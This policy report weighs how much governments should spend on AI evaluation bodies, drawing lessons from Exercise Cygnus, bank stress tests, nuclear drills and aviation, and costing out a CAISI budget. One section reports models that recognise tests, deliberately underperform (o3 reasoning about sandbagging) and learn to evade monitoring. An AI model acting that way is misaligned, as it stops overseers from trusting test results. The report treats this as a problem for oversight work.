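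Higher trust did predict fewer infections. If every country had matched Denmark's level of trust between citizens, there might have been 40% fewer infections worldwide, and matching its trust in government might have meant 13% fewer. These figures assume that trust caused the difference, which the study could not establish. Trust between citizens tends to be lower where inequality and corruption are high, and either could have contributed to the higher infection rates. But trust could plausibly have reduced infections, because people in high-trust countries were also more likely to get vaccinated.

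Both studies used IHME's estimates but disagreed, including on whether effective government was associated with better results. The index may therefore help distinguish very poor countries from very rich ones, but its ranking of the top countries was close to useless for predicting results. Its makers later added questions on scaling up testing and on misinformation, bringing the total to 171, according to the GHS Index. The United States still ranked first in 2021, after more than a year of the pandemic.

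### Exercise Cygnus

The 2019 index gave Britain the world's highest score for rapid response. By then, the British government had unpublished evidence that the country was not ready.

In October 2016, about 950 people from British ministries, the health service and local emergency bodies spent three days rehearsing their response to an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. In the scenario, up to half the population would fall ill and between 200,000 and 400,000 people would die. The 2017 report on the exercise concluded that Britain's plans and capacity could not cope with a severe pandemic. No one had an overview of what all the organisations planned to do. Local officials also doubted that care services could look after the patients whom hospitals would discharge early to free beds. In spring 2020, hospitals discharged thousands of patients into care homes, where Covid-19 killed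 many residents.

The report listed 22 lessons. By June 2020 the government had fully acted on only eight, partly because preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal took officials away from pandemic work. The government published the report only in October 2020, months after The Guardian released a leaked copy. Cygnus did have some practical benefit. Officials drafted emergency legislation afterwards, and parts of it went into the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within days in March 2020.

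The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. The report concluded that Britain had been badly prepared and had planned for the wrong pandemic. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that influenza topped the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The government's preparations did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Planners had concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead, and had thought much less about stopping transmission. Even if the government had acted on all 22 lessons, it would still have lacked a large-scale contact-tracing system.

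Eight months before Cygnus, officials had rehearsed a scenario closer to Covid-19. Alice, a much smaller exercise, simulated an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. Its participants called for better ways to track patients' contacts and for work on quarantine, but little was done. The inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also said the government should publish the findings of each emergency exercise within three months and a plan to act on them within six.

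The American government had a similar warning in 2019, when its health department ran Crimson Contagion, an influenza pandemic exercise, with other federal agencies and 12 states. The draft report, dated October 2019, described confusion over who was in charge and shortages of money and equipment. The index ranked the United States first that same month. The New York Times made the report public in March 2020.

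### Bank stress tests

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in an imagined recession and whether its capital would cover the losses. In early 2009, American regulators tested the country's 19 largest banking groups, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets. The banks estimated their own potential losses, and more than 150 supervisors, economists and analysts checked and adjusted the figures.

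In May 2009 the regulators published the results for each bank. They estimated that the 19 banks could lose about $600 billion over two years, and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital. The ten had one month to present a plan and six months to raise the money. The Treasury promised to provide whatever investors would not, and only GMAC, a car lender, needed this help.

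None of the 19 banks collapsed in the following years. The recession was roughly as bad as the test's harsher scenario. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, slightly above the scenario's 8.9%, and 9.6% in 2010, below its 10.3%. The test doesn't show that the banks could have survived something much worse, and low interest rates and other government support also helped them. But the test identified a shortage of capital while there was time to act, and the banks made up most of it within six months.

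In July 2011 the European Banking Authority (EBA) published stress test results for 90 banks. Eight failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed, with core capital projected to be 10.4% of its risk-weighted assets after a recession, more than twice the 5% required. Less than three months later, Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian business for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of the group's borrowing.

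Dexia had funded long-term loans with short-term borrowing, and its immediate problem was that lenders withdrew as Europe's debt crisis spread. The test did not examine whether a bank could keep borrowing, and it made little allowance for losses on government bonds that banks meant to keep until repayment. In December 2011 the EBA published a new exercise, which valued those bonds at market prices and raised the pass mark to 9%. The shortfall rose to €114.7 billion, partly because of the higher pass mark.

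National supervisors also did much of the checking in Europe, and some had reason to want their own country's banks to pass. But the EBA deserves some credit for publishing each bank's government bond holdings, because investors could use these figures to run harsher tests of their own.

### Emergency drills at American nuclear plants

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required nuclear plants to have a tested emergency plan in order to operate. Every two years, each plant holds a full exercise with state and local authorities. The NRC inspects the plant's performance, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) grades the authorities.

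The grades cover specific decisions. The plant's staff must declare the right level of emergency within 15 minutes of the warning signs, notify the authorities within another 15 minutes, and recommend steps such as evacuation. Each plant reports the share of these decisions it made correctly and on time over two years, and the NRC pays closer attention to the plant if that share falls below 90%. When FEMA finds a serious fault in the local response, the authorities normally have to correct it and demonstrate the correction in a new drill. If emergency plans no longer protect the public and nobody fixes them within four months, the NRC must decide whether to shut down the reactor.

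The NRC also tries to keep the exercises from becoming predictable. For years they usually ended with a large release of radiation, so staff could guess what would happen next. Since 2011 plants have had to vary the scenarios and include an armed attack, a fast-moving accident, and an accident with little or no release.

The system still has weaknesses. Plants score many of their own decisions, and NRC inspectors mainly check whether the plants noticed their mistakes. Almost all plants score above 90%, so the scores do little to distinguish them. In 2003 a review for New York State, led by the former FEMA director James Lee Witt, found that the emergency plans around the Indian Point plant complied with the regulations but would not adequately protect people from a fast, large release of radiation.

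Nobody knows whether the plants with the best scores would handle a real disaster better, because no American plant has had a major release since the drills began. Japan offers an indirect comparison. Its government also held nuclear drills, but the parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima disaster found that they were a formality and had not prepared people for a severe accident. The emergency centre five kilometres from the plant had no filters to keep out radioactive particles, although government auditors had recommended them in 2009, and staff had to abandon it within days of the accident.

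### What made some measures more useful

The clearest lesson comes from Britain, which scored well on a preparedness index based on public documents. But when people tried to use the country's plans in an exercise, they found that the plans didn't fit together. A researcher reading each plan separately could not easily have discovered this.

Finding a fault achieves little unless somebody has to fix it. Cygnus exposed the weakness in care services more than three years before Covid-19, but the officials responsible faced no deadline and the public did not know about it. The American banks had six months to fix theirs, and a nuclear plant that does not fix its faults can ultimately lose permission to operate. Deadlines also need funding. American regulators could be honest in the 2009 test because the Treasury had promised to cover any shortfall, whereas European supervisors might have started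 a panic by failing a bank that no government was ready to rescue.

The choice of scenario matters just as much, because a rigorous test of the wrong danger can give false reassurance. Dexia passed a test of its capital and then could not find enough lenders. British planners rehearsed for influenza on a large scale but for a coronavirus only on a small one. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios that FEMA once used for national planning involved terrorism, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Their alternative, capability-based planning, starts from what a government would need to do in many different emergencies.

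The case for independent marking is harder to prove. Outsiders checked the figures in both bank tests, and Dexia would have passed whoever marked it because of what the test left out. In Cygnus, the government assessed itself and still reached a harsh conclusion, which may have been easier because officials did not expect to publish it. Independent markers probably matter most when a good score brings a reward or a bad one costs money.

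### Measures of preparedness for AI

The broadest attempt so far to measure preparedness is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. It assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, using 130 yes-or-no questions on topics such as laws, public bodies, incident reporting and budgets. Each indicator has five tiers, and the top two count as "relatively stable arrangements". Sixteen countries reached that level for monitoring risks and about 40% did for responding to incidents, but only seven did for the indicator that includes government resources and six for incident reporting.

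These results give very little information about whether a country has enough money or staff. The funding question is only whether a dedicated budget is public, regardless of its size, so UK AISI's £66 million and the American centre's $10 million would get the same answer. None of the 130 questions covers an evaluation body's staff numbers, its computing power or its access to developers' models before release. A country can reach the second-highest tier for resources without a dedicated budget if it has a permanent body, rules for the government's own use of AI and, for example, a training programme for officials.

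Like the health index, this one relies on public documents, so a country could look less prepared when it has only become less open. After the administration told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing evaluations, researchers would have found less evidence of American testing, no matter how much testing continued. The World Internet Conference acknowledges that missing evidence does not prove that an arrangement doesn't exist. It also avoids one of the health index's mistakes by not publishing an overall ranking.

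It also improves on the health index because some questions require a record of action since 2024, not just a plan. But a country can reach the top tier for incident response without holding an exercise if it has handled a real incident and reviewed it afterwards. This is reasonable in principle, since a real incident is a harder test, but the score doesn't depend on how well the government handled it. A poor result also doesn't oblige any government to act. The project's two leaders work in Beijing and Cambridge, and both China and Britain are assessed, but this is a minor concern because the project doesn't rank countries.

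It is too early to know whether the scores predict anything. The researchers stopped collecting evidence on 31 August 2026, seven weeks before the PHP emergency. Of the three European countries whose governments took well-known services offline, only France is in the sample.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for comparing the policies of seven countries and the EU. It scores whether responsible institutions could carry out their commitments, but states that it assesses what policies provide on paper and does not estimate results. This is a fair use of such scores, whereas the trouble with the health index began when people treated its inventory of plans as a forecast.

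The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, reviewed the American government's preparedness in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) without scoring it. The review examines whether the government can notice new AI risks, change its policies quickly and contain an incident, and it concludes that existing arrangements are insufficient. Its recommendations include making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks, preparing contingency plans, and holding regular exercises with companies.

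Five months later, Claude Mythos Preview exposed several of the weaknesses that CNAS had described. Agencies did not know who was in charge of access, and CISA waited two months for the model. The CNAS review has a better record than the health index, though a review that lists many gaps is likely to be right about some of them. CNAS also expected that voluntary information-sharing by developers would become insufficient over time. That had not clearly happened in the United States by the end of 2026, since CAISI had been able to test the leading American models. In Britain, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 fits the prediction better.

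The CNAS review covers a good range of dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and its authors work outside the government. But it relies on published plans and expert judgement, and the government has no duty to respond to it. It also has no scores or fixed set of questions, so it would be difficult to repeat the review and tell whether the country had improved.

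Governments have held a few exercises involving AI. In June 2024, CISA brought together more than 50 experts from agencies and companies to talk through a simulated security incident involving an AI system. About 150 people joined a second exercise that September. In January 2025, CISA published a guide, based partly on these discussions, to help companies and agencies voluntarily share information about such incidents. It did not publish an assessment of how the participants performed.

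These exercises tested cooperation, which turned out to be a weakness in 2026. But a guide to sharing information after an incident did not settle who should receive a dangerous new model before one. CISA's exercises therefore shared two faults with Cygnus. Their scenarios differed in an important way from the emergency that followed, and nobody had to fix the problems participants found.

The World Internet Conference's results imply that at least seven of its 24 countries have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024. It identified these exercises mainly from reports by regional networks of computer emergency teams, whose members practise responding to cyberattacks. Such drills are useful for that, but they would not test whether a minister could obtain a model, understand an evaluation and order a response within days.

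Britain has recently made its testing of general emergency preparedness more demanding. In 2026 the government assessed all 23 of its national emergency response capabilities and, for the first time, had a separate team challenge the findings, according to Mengesha and colleagues. But Britain's risk register treats AI as a long-term pressure rather than a possible sudden emergency. The assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any that officials consider extremely unlikely. Britain's exercises could therefore leave out an AI emergency, much as they largely left out a coronavirus before 2020.

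## Which features of AI make these comparisons hold or fail?

Most of the evidence for funding oversight in advance comes from older fields, so its value for AI depends on how closely AI resembles them. AI is similar in who suffers the harm and who holds the information, but AI models change much faster than banks and reactors do.

### What AI shares with older industries

Frontier AI, like a nuclear reactor or a deepwater well, could cause rare but very severe harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped produce, describes loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity. The potential for such harm strengthens the case for standing capacity, because an agency can't learn by trial and error from events so rare and damaging. Their rarity also makes the funding hard to defend,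 since in most years the agency will have no visible results.

Many of the harms would fall on people who neither build nor buy the models. A company whose model helps a criminal break into a hospital may pay for little of the damage, and Bengio and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how well existing liability law will handle such cases. A developer that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Oil companies and banks had similar incentives. This is a good argument for public oversight, though a government could also make the companies liable or charge them for the tests.

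Developers also know much more than outsiders about how they trained a model, what went wrong and how it scored on internal tests. Sometimes outsiders don't even know that a model exists. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The public learned of them from METR, which had spent 11 weeks investigating the company from the inside.

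Anthropic said in August that its AI was not yet speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR then estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, so the company may still have been right. But outsiders with access reached a less reassuring conclusion than the company's own report did, and that difference supports paying for people who can use such access.

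Monitoring frontier developers costs little because there are so few of them. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that building models by scaling up training takes so many advanced chips and so much electricity that regulators can find the companies by tracking these resources. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The small number of developers weakens the case for a very large monitoring body. A few hundred people could follow a handful of companies closely, whereas the offshore drilling regulator had thousands of facilities to inspect.

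Caputo warned that this advantage might not last. If progress came to depend more on better methods than on scale, more companies could reach the frontier, using less conspicuous equipment. The leading group has stayed small so far. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, so a regulator that counted only chips would have missed the acceleration.

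### Speed

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated in November that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Over a period of *t* months, task length therefore grows by a factor of

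2^(*t* ÷ 3.6)

The length of tasks that AI models can complete grows by a factor of about 2.6 in five months, the time it took to build UK AISI's Zero Energy test, and by a factor of about 10 in a year. American agencies start drafting a budget roughly 18 months before the fiscal year it covers. If the trend continued, they would be planning for models that could complete tasks 32 times as long as today's models can.

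The pace has also increased. In February, Bengio and colleagues put the average doubling time since 2019 at seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis of METR's earlier data, found growth of about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons would still grow by a factor of 8 to 13 a year. Their absolute values are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. ErnestScribbler could not test for the bias in the doubling time that would arise if METR had given its harder tasks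 to more skilled people.

Equal multiples also don't mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people 2 minutes and tasks that took them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Some of the earlier growth was therefore easier to achieve than it looked. This matters less now because the best models can do tasks far longer than 30 minutes.

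A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can mark every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from inside OpenAI and Google in which AI handled much shorter tasks. In OpenAI's own data, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several other measures, but cautions that it may not extend to work that is hard to check.

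These objections make METR's 3.6-month doubling time a poor forecast of how fast AI will change office work. They apply less to hacking, which is software work with an obvious test of success. UK AISI's separate estimate for hacking was similar, a doubling every 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview has since exceeded that trend. METR's figure is much weaker evidence about AI help with biological weapons or about loss of control.

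Rapid AI progress strengthens the case for having staff and access agreements ready early, and for building specialised tests late. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, add that understanding a new technology and developing a response already takes years, and that institutions may not speed up as AI does. But they acknowledge that faster progress could push governments to reform, and that AI could help governments forecast and adapt.

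### Tests that go out of date

An AI test becomes useless once most models get nearly full marks, because it can no longer distinguish between them, whereas a test of a reactor's cooling pumps remains useful for as long as the reactor runs.

METR has had trouble measuring better models with its own tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR needed longer ones as models improved. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at between 5 and 66 hours. Too few tasks were hard enough for the model to fail, so METR could tell that it was very capable but not how capable. Mythos Preview then solved nearly all the tasks at the 50% level.

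Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replies that the tasks would still be difficult if METR demanded success 80% or 95% of the time. This is a fair point for an employer who needs reliable work, but an attacker can try again after a failure. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of five and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. Raising the pass mark on a hacking test would mean that models take longer to pass it, but would not show how dangerous they are.

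Building tests is therefore an ongoing cost. Tests that a government pays for once may be of little use a year later, but a permanent team can keep replacing them. AI cannot yet take over this work. Models have designed evaluations for METR's staff, but the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

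### Models that recognise a test

Leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In one such test, OpenAI's o3 model produced reasoning text about the possibility that it was being tested and about whether to perform badly on purpose. These results come from artificial settings and may not carry over to ordinary use, but evaluation bodies also test models in artificial settings.

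AI models that behave differently when tested have a close parallel in the car industry. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and to limit pollution fully only during the test. Researchers had uncovered the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model can acquire such behaviour in training without anyone intending it. The developer's staff may then not know about it, so questioning them would not reveal it.

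Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic, reading the model's reasoning and comparing test results with behaviour after release. This work takes skilled people a lot of time. Bengio and colleagues report that methods for suppressing the behaviour have reduced but not eliminated it, and that penalties can teach a model to evade monitoring instead. This feature strengthens the case for experienced staff and monitoring but weakens the case for simply running more tests, because a pass proves less than it does in other industries.

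### No accident record

The world's nuclear reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had three major accidents, or roughly one every 7,000 reactor-years. Regulators can use this rate as a starting point, although designs differ and the number of accidents is small.

No such estimate is possible for AI. When a type of disaster has not happened in *T* years, a standard statistical rule gives 3 ÷ *T* a year as the highest rate that fits the record, at 95% confidence. OpenAI released ChatGPT four years ago, in November 2022. If general-purpose AI has caused no catastrophe since then, the rate could still be as high as 0.75 a year, or three every four years. For models as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which have existed for eight months, the limit is 4.5 a year. The record so far is almost no evidence that the danger is small, and it doesn't show that the danger is large.

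Expert judgement does not provide a usable probability of an AI disaster. According to Mengesha and colleagues, forecasts of when AI will reach particular levels differ by orders of magnitude. They also note that some forecasts put the likelihood of AI disasters well above once in 100,000 years, the level below which Britain's national risk assessment ignores emerging risks. Without a usable probability, a government cannot show that either £10 million or £1 billion is the right amount to spend.

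Mengesha and colleagues' capability-based planning does not need such a probability. They tried it on 13 of the 65 government capabilities on their list. In the great majority of cases, they judged that a government could not have the capability ready in time without preparing. Existing agencies could cover part of the response to biological and cyber threats, but much less of the response to loss of control or to AI-enabled concentration of power. The researchers made these ratings themselves, with at most two per capability, so the ratings are better as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about governments.

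### Disputed risks

Experts disagree about whether AI could escape human control, whereas everyone accepts that banks fail and wells blow out. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider even human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the danger in time.

Disagreement over loss of control makes it hard to justify spending large sums on that risk alone. But in Mengesha and colleagues' pilot, loss of control was also one of the dangers for which governments could borrow least from existing agencies, so a government that waits for agreement may have little to build on. The dispute affects the rest of the budget less, because an official who thinks loss of control is science fiction may still want to know whether a model can hack a power company. Testing for either risk would use the same computers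 and secure rooms, and many of the same staff.

### Skills and open weights

The people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues note that independent researchers often can't afford the computing power to study training as well as company staff can. The offshore drilling regulator was in a similar position. It knew far less than the oil companies about containing a deepwater blowout.

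AI adds a difficulty that oil did not, because AI companies can use their unreleased models in their own work. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model told METR they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such self-reports are probably too high, but if even a small part of the gain is real, public evaluators who have only released models will fall behind in tools as well as knowledge. This strengthens the case for hiring evaluators early and giving them access to unreleased models. It could also support leaving more of the testing to the companies, with outsiders checking it.

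Open weights create a different problem because developers cannot recall them or see how people use them. In February, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. By that estimate, open models will match Mythos Preview's general abilities by April 2027, though their hacking ability could catch up earlier or later than that.

Testing closed models gives a government some warning of capabilities that everyone will soon have, which is a strong reason to test them early. The warning helps only if someone uses the months before then to fix vulnerable systems, so some of the money may do more good at a cyber defence agency. Open weights also make monitoring more expensive, because a body that can follow five companies cannot follow everyone who downloads a model.

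### How well each comparison fits

The studies of workplace inspections have the best statistics, but they are hard to apply to AI because evaluators have few companies to visit and often look for abilities nobody has seen before.

**Nuclear power** resembles AI in having a small number of sites to inspect. The American regulator has long stationed inspectors at every nuclear plant, and a government could do the same at each of the main AI developers for a modest sum. The comparison fails on pace, because AI changes faster than reactors do. American reactors are first licensed for 40 years, and an inspector who learned the plant ten years ago still knows most of it. Nuclear agencies also share a standard scale for classifying accidents, so they can quickly tell each other how serious one is. Mengesha argues that AI harms are harder to classify, since a cyberattack might also disable the safety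 systems of a biology laboratory. Nuclear experience is therefore useful for deciding where inspectors should work, but much less so for deciding how often they need retraining or new tests.

**Pandemics** resemble AI in being hard to predict and in spreading easily. In 2019 nobody knew which virus would come next, just as nobody knew early in 2026 how far AI's hacking ability would jump in April. Published model weights can cross borders as easily as a virus, but they do harm only when somebody uses them.

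An AI developer builds a model, measures what it can do and chooses when to release it, so a government can examine the danger before release. Health authorities rarely get that chance with a natural virus. Pandemics are therefore a better guide to planning a response than to deciding how many testers to hire. Under the International Health Regulations, a country that identifies a possible international emergency must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. Mengesha lists this duty among the arrangements AI governance could adapt.

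The comparison with **aviation** holds for delegated testing, since AI developers run most of the tests on their own models, much as Boeing did for the 737 MAX. In both fields, the government needs enough experts to judge the company's work, even if it doesn't repeat the tests.

AI has no equivalent of aviation's settled standards. Aircraft engineers must show that a failure capable of destroying an airliner is extremely improbable, which usually means less than once in a billion flight hours. Bengio and colleagues write that nobody can yet give that kind of numerical assurance about an AI system. Developers have published their own thresholds for dangerous abilities, but these differ substantially, and Mengesha and colleagues found no reliable way for outsiders to confirm whether a model has crossed one. An AI company that tests its own model also partly decides what counts as safe. Delegating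 tests to companies therefore probably requires more outside expertise per test in AI than in aviation.

The comparison with **banking** holds for confidential supervision. Bank examiners see loan files and internal risk reports that the public never sees, and can privately demand changes. AI needs similar supervision. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. A public supervisor could see such evidence and act on it while keeping it secret. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting on matters such as how companies divide their computing power and how often AI systems subvert their controls. Banks already file regular reports of this kind.

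The comparison with bank supervision is weaker on measurement, because supervisors can express much of a bank's safety in a few capital and cash ratios. It also fails on timing.

### A bank examiner's year and a year of models

American law has long required a full on-site examination of most banks every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. The table compares a typical yearly examination cycle with eight of the models that Anthropic and OpenAI produced in 2026. It leaves out the two companies' other releases, Anthropic's three unreleased models and all other developers.

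| Months of 2026 | Bank examiner | Some new models from Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | Requests records, visits the bank, reviews loans | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| April to July | Rates the bank, sends the report, gets the board's reply | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 (also released as Fable 5), GPT-5.6 |
| August to December | Checks repairs, plans the next visit | Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra |

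A bank will probably have changed only a little by its next examination. American banking assets grew by only about 5% a year between 2016 and 2022, and most of the loans from the last examination will still be on the books. An AI evaluator on the same schedule would have tested Opus 4.6 in the first quarter and none of the other seven models in the table until 2027. By then, if METR's trend holds, models could complete tasks about ten times as long. Assets and task length measure different things, but the contrast shows how much faster findings go out of date in AI than in banking.

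Testing these eight models alone would occupy one team for 48 to 64 weeks. This assumes that automated and manual tests take two to four weeks per model, as in UK AISI's 2024 timings, and that a full assessment takes another four. The work would also come in bursts, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 arrived within weeks of each other.

Bank supervisors know that yearly visits are too infrequent for some banks. Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. The largest American banks have teams of examiners who work on them all year, reviewing one part of the business after another. This would suit AI developers much better than yearly visits. A resident team could follow a model through training and have tests ready before release, but colleagues elsewhere would still need to build new tests and monitor the open models that no single company controls.

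## What would it cost to do the work already assigned?

Governments have asked these bodies to do more than test new models. The American centre also has to write security standards, study Chinese AI and advise other agencies, and the EU AI Office has to enforce a law. One way to estimate a routine budget is to list the tasks and price the people and computers they need, and another is to look at what similar bodies spend. For the American centre, estimates from these two methods range from $26 million to $850 million a year.

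### Adding up the tasks

In May 2026 IFP published a task-by-task estimate for CAISI. The tasks came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 2025 announcement of the renamed centre and from the AI Action Plan a month later. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the Trump-allied America First Policy Institute, lists 15 tasks for the centre in the Action Plan alone, ranging from testing Chinese models for propaganda to helping write standards for high-security data centres. The plan recommends these tasks but doesn't legally require them.

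IFP grouped the tasks into four workstreams, spoke to people at leading evaluation organisations, and compared its staffing figures with those of bodies such as UK AISI. It priced each post at about $350,000 a year. To get that figure, it took $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplied it by 1.8, roughly the ratio of NIST's internal running costs to its salaries.

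IFP then added the cost of leaders and support staff, and 10% for other overheads. To that subtotal it added 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. The table shows the version of the centre that could carry out every task. The workstream costs, percentages and total are IFP's, and the other figures follow from them.

| Item | Cost per year | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
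| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leaders and support staff | About $12.7 million | About 36 |
| Other overheads (10%) | About $6.5 million | |
| Contracts and grants (10%) | About $7.1 million | |
| Computing (8%) | About $5.7 million | |
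| Total | $84 million | About 184 |

IFP's estimate has two inconsistencies, though neither changes its rough size. IFP's stated ratio of six to ten technical people for each support worker would give 15 to 25 support staff instead of 36, and a total of $74 million to $79 million. IFP also calls $84 million a minimum in its summary and a maximum in its appendix.

IFP's cheaper version costs $26 million, which at the same percentages would pay for about 57 people. This centre would set basic standards and test new American and foreign models for the most serious dangers, such as help with hacking or biological weapons. It would have little capacity to guide what intelligence agencies collect on foreign AI and could not add AI incidents to industry's emergency response standards, so it would give up some of the work most useful in a crisis.

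### Computing

The $5.7 million for computing would pay for a lot of testing at recent prices. In 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led by Princeton researchers, ran 21,730 attempts by AI agents at various tests for about $40,000, or less than $2 each. Attempts at UK AISI's Zero Energy network cost far more, with a median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the centre gave every model ten attempts at each of 100 tasks as expensive as Zero Energy, testing would cost $168,000 per model, and $5.7 million would cover about 34 models a year. The limited centre would have about $1.8 million, enough for about ten.

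Costs could rise quickly if testers let models work for longer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites UK AISI research from March 2026 in which larger budgets led to higher success rates on hacking tasks. A month later, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's token limit. If the centre spent ten times as much on each attempt, testing the same 34 models would cost $57 million, more than the cost of staffing all four workstreams. Falling prices would offset some of this, but evaluators would probably also want to set longer tasks.

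The price of an attempt also excludes the computing needed to train a model further or to test it in secret. Classified computing is scarce. In 2025 the US military's Central Command acquired 28 advanced Nvidia chips for classified work, according to the America First Policy Institute. Its chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much. Commercial data centres had tens of thousands of the same chips. UK AISI can use public supercomputers, but Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear guidance in the AI Act on where the EU AI Office should get its computing.

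An 8% share is therefore reasonable for a centre that runs today's tests on the developers' own systems, but probably too low for one that has to buy secure machines.

### How long tests last

IFP expects that the centre's tests, once built, could run for many years before needing major updates. Staff could then move from building tests to running them. Recent experience suggests that tests of ability will need updating sooner. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy sooner than UK AISI had expected, and METR has had to replace tasks that became too easy.

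This wouldn't raise the first year's budget, which already pays for people to build tests and people to run them. But most of the 70 people in the largest workstream would have to keep building replacements, so the centre could not count on moving them to other work later. Some tests should last longer, such as a check for Chinese propaganda, which does not become too easy just because models get better at hacking.

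### Staff and contractors

Support staff could change the total more than computing does at current prices. UK AISI said in August 2025 that it employed about 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That is almost two other employees for every technical one. IFP assumed one for every six to ten technical staff, which would give an institute with 90 technical staff only about 100 people in total.

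Some of UK AISI's other employees work on policy and strategy, which IFP counts within its workstreams. But if the 119 people in IFP's three mainly technical workstreams needed other staff in the same proportion as UK AISI's technical staff, the centre would employ about 330 people and cost about $150 million. The cost estimate is high because IFP uses the same rate for every post, which it acknowledges is too high for administrators.

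The same rate is too low for senior researchers. METR offers technical staff $200,000 to $340,000, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. Paying the middle of that range for all 148 workstream posts would add about $26 million to IFP's total, if overheads rose in proportion.

The EU AI Office's use of contractors suggests that IFP's 10% for outside help may also be low. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported a €9.08 million tender for help assessing the risks of general-purpose models and monitoring compliance. That is about a fifth of the Office's starting budget of €46.5 million, though the two sums may cover different periods.

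The centre could need less if other agencies did some of its work. IFP expects the Energy and Homeland Security departments to share work on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Trump's executive order of June 2026 also gave some of the work on measuring hacking ability to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. Moving work to another agency lowers the centre's budget, but taxpayers save money only if the other agency already has the staff and computers.

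### Do only supporters produce high estimates?

IFP does not seem to have inflated its estimate, since most of the corrections above raise it. Its assumptions are still worth checking, because IFP campaigns for a larger centre and some of the evaluation organisations it consulted could win contracts if the centre grew.

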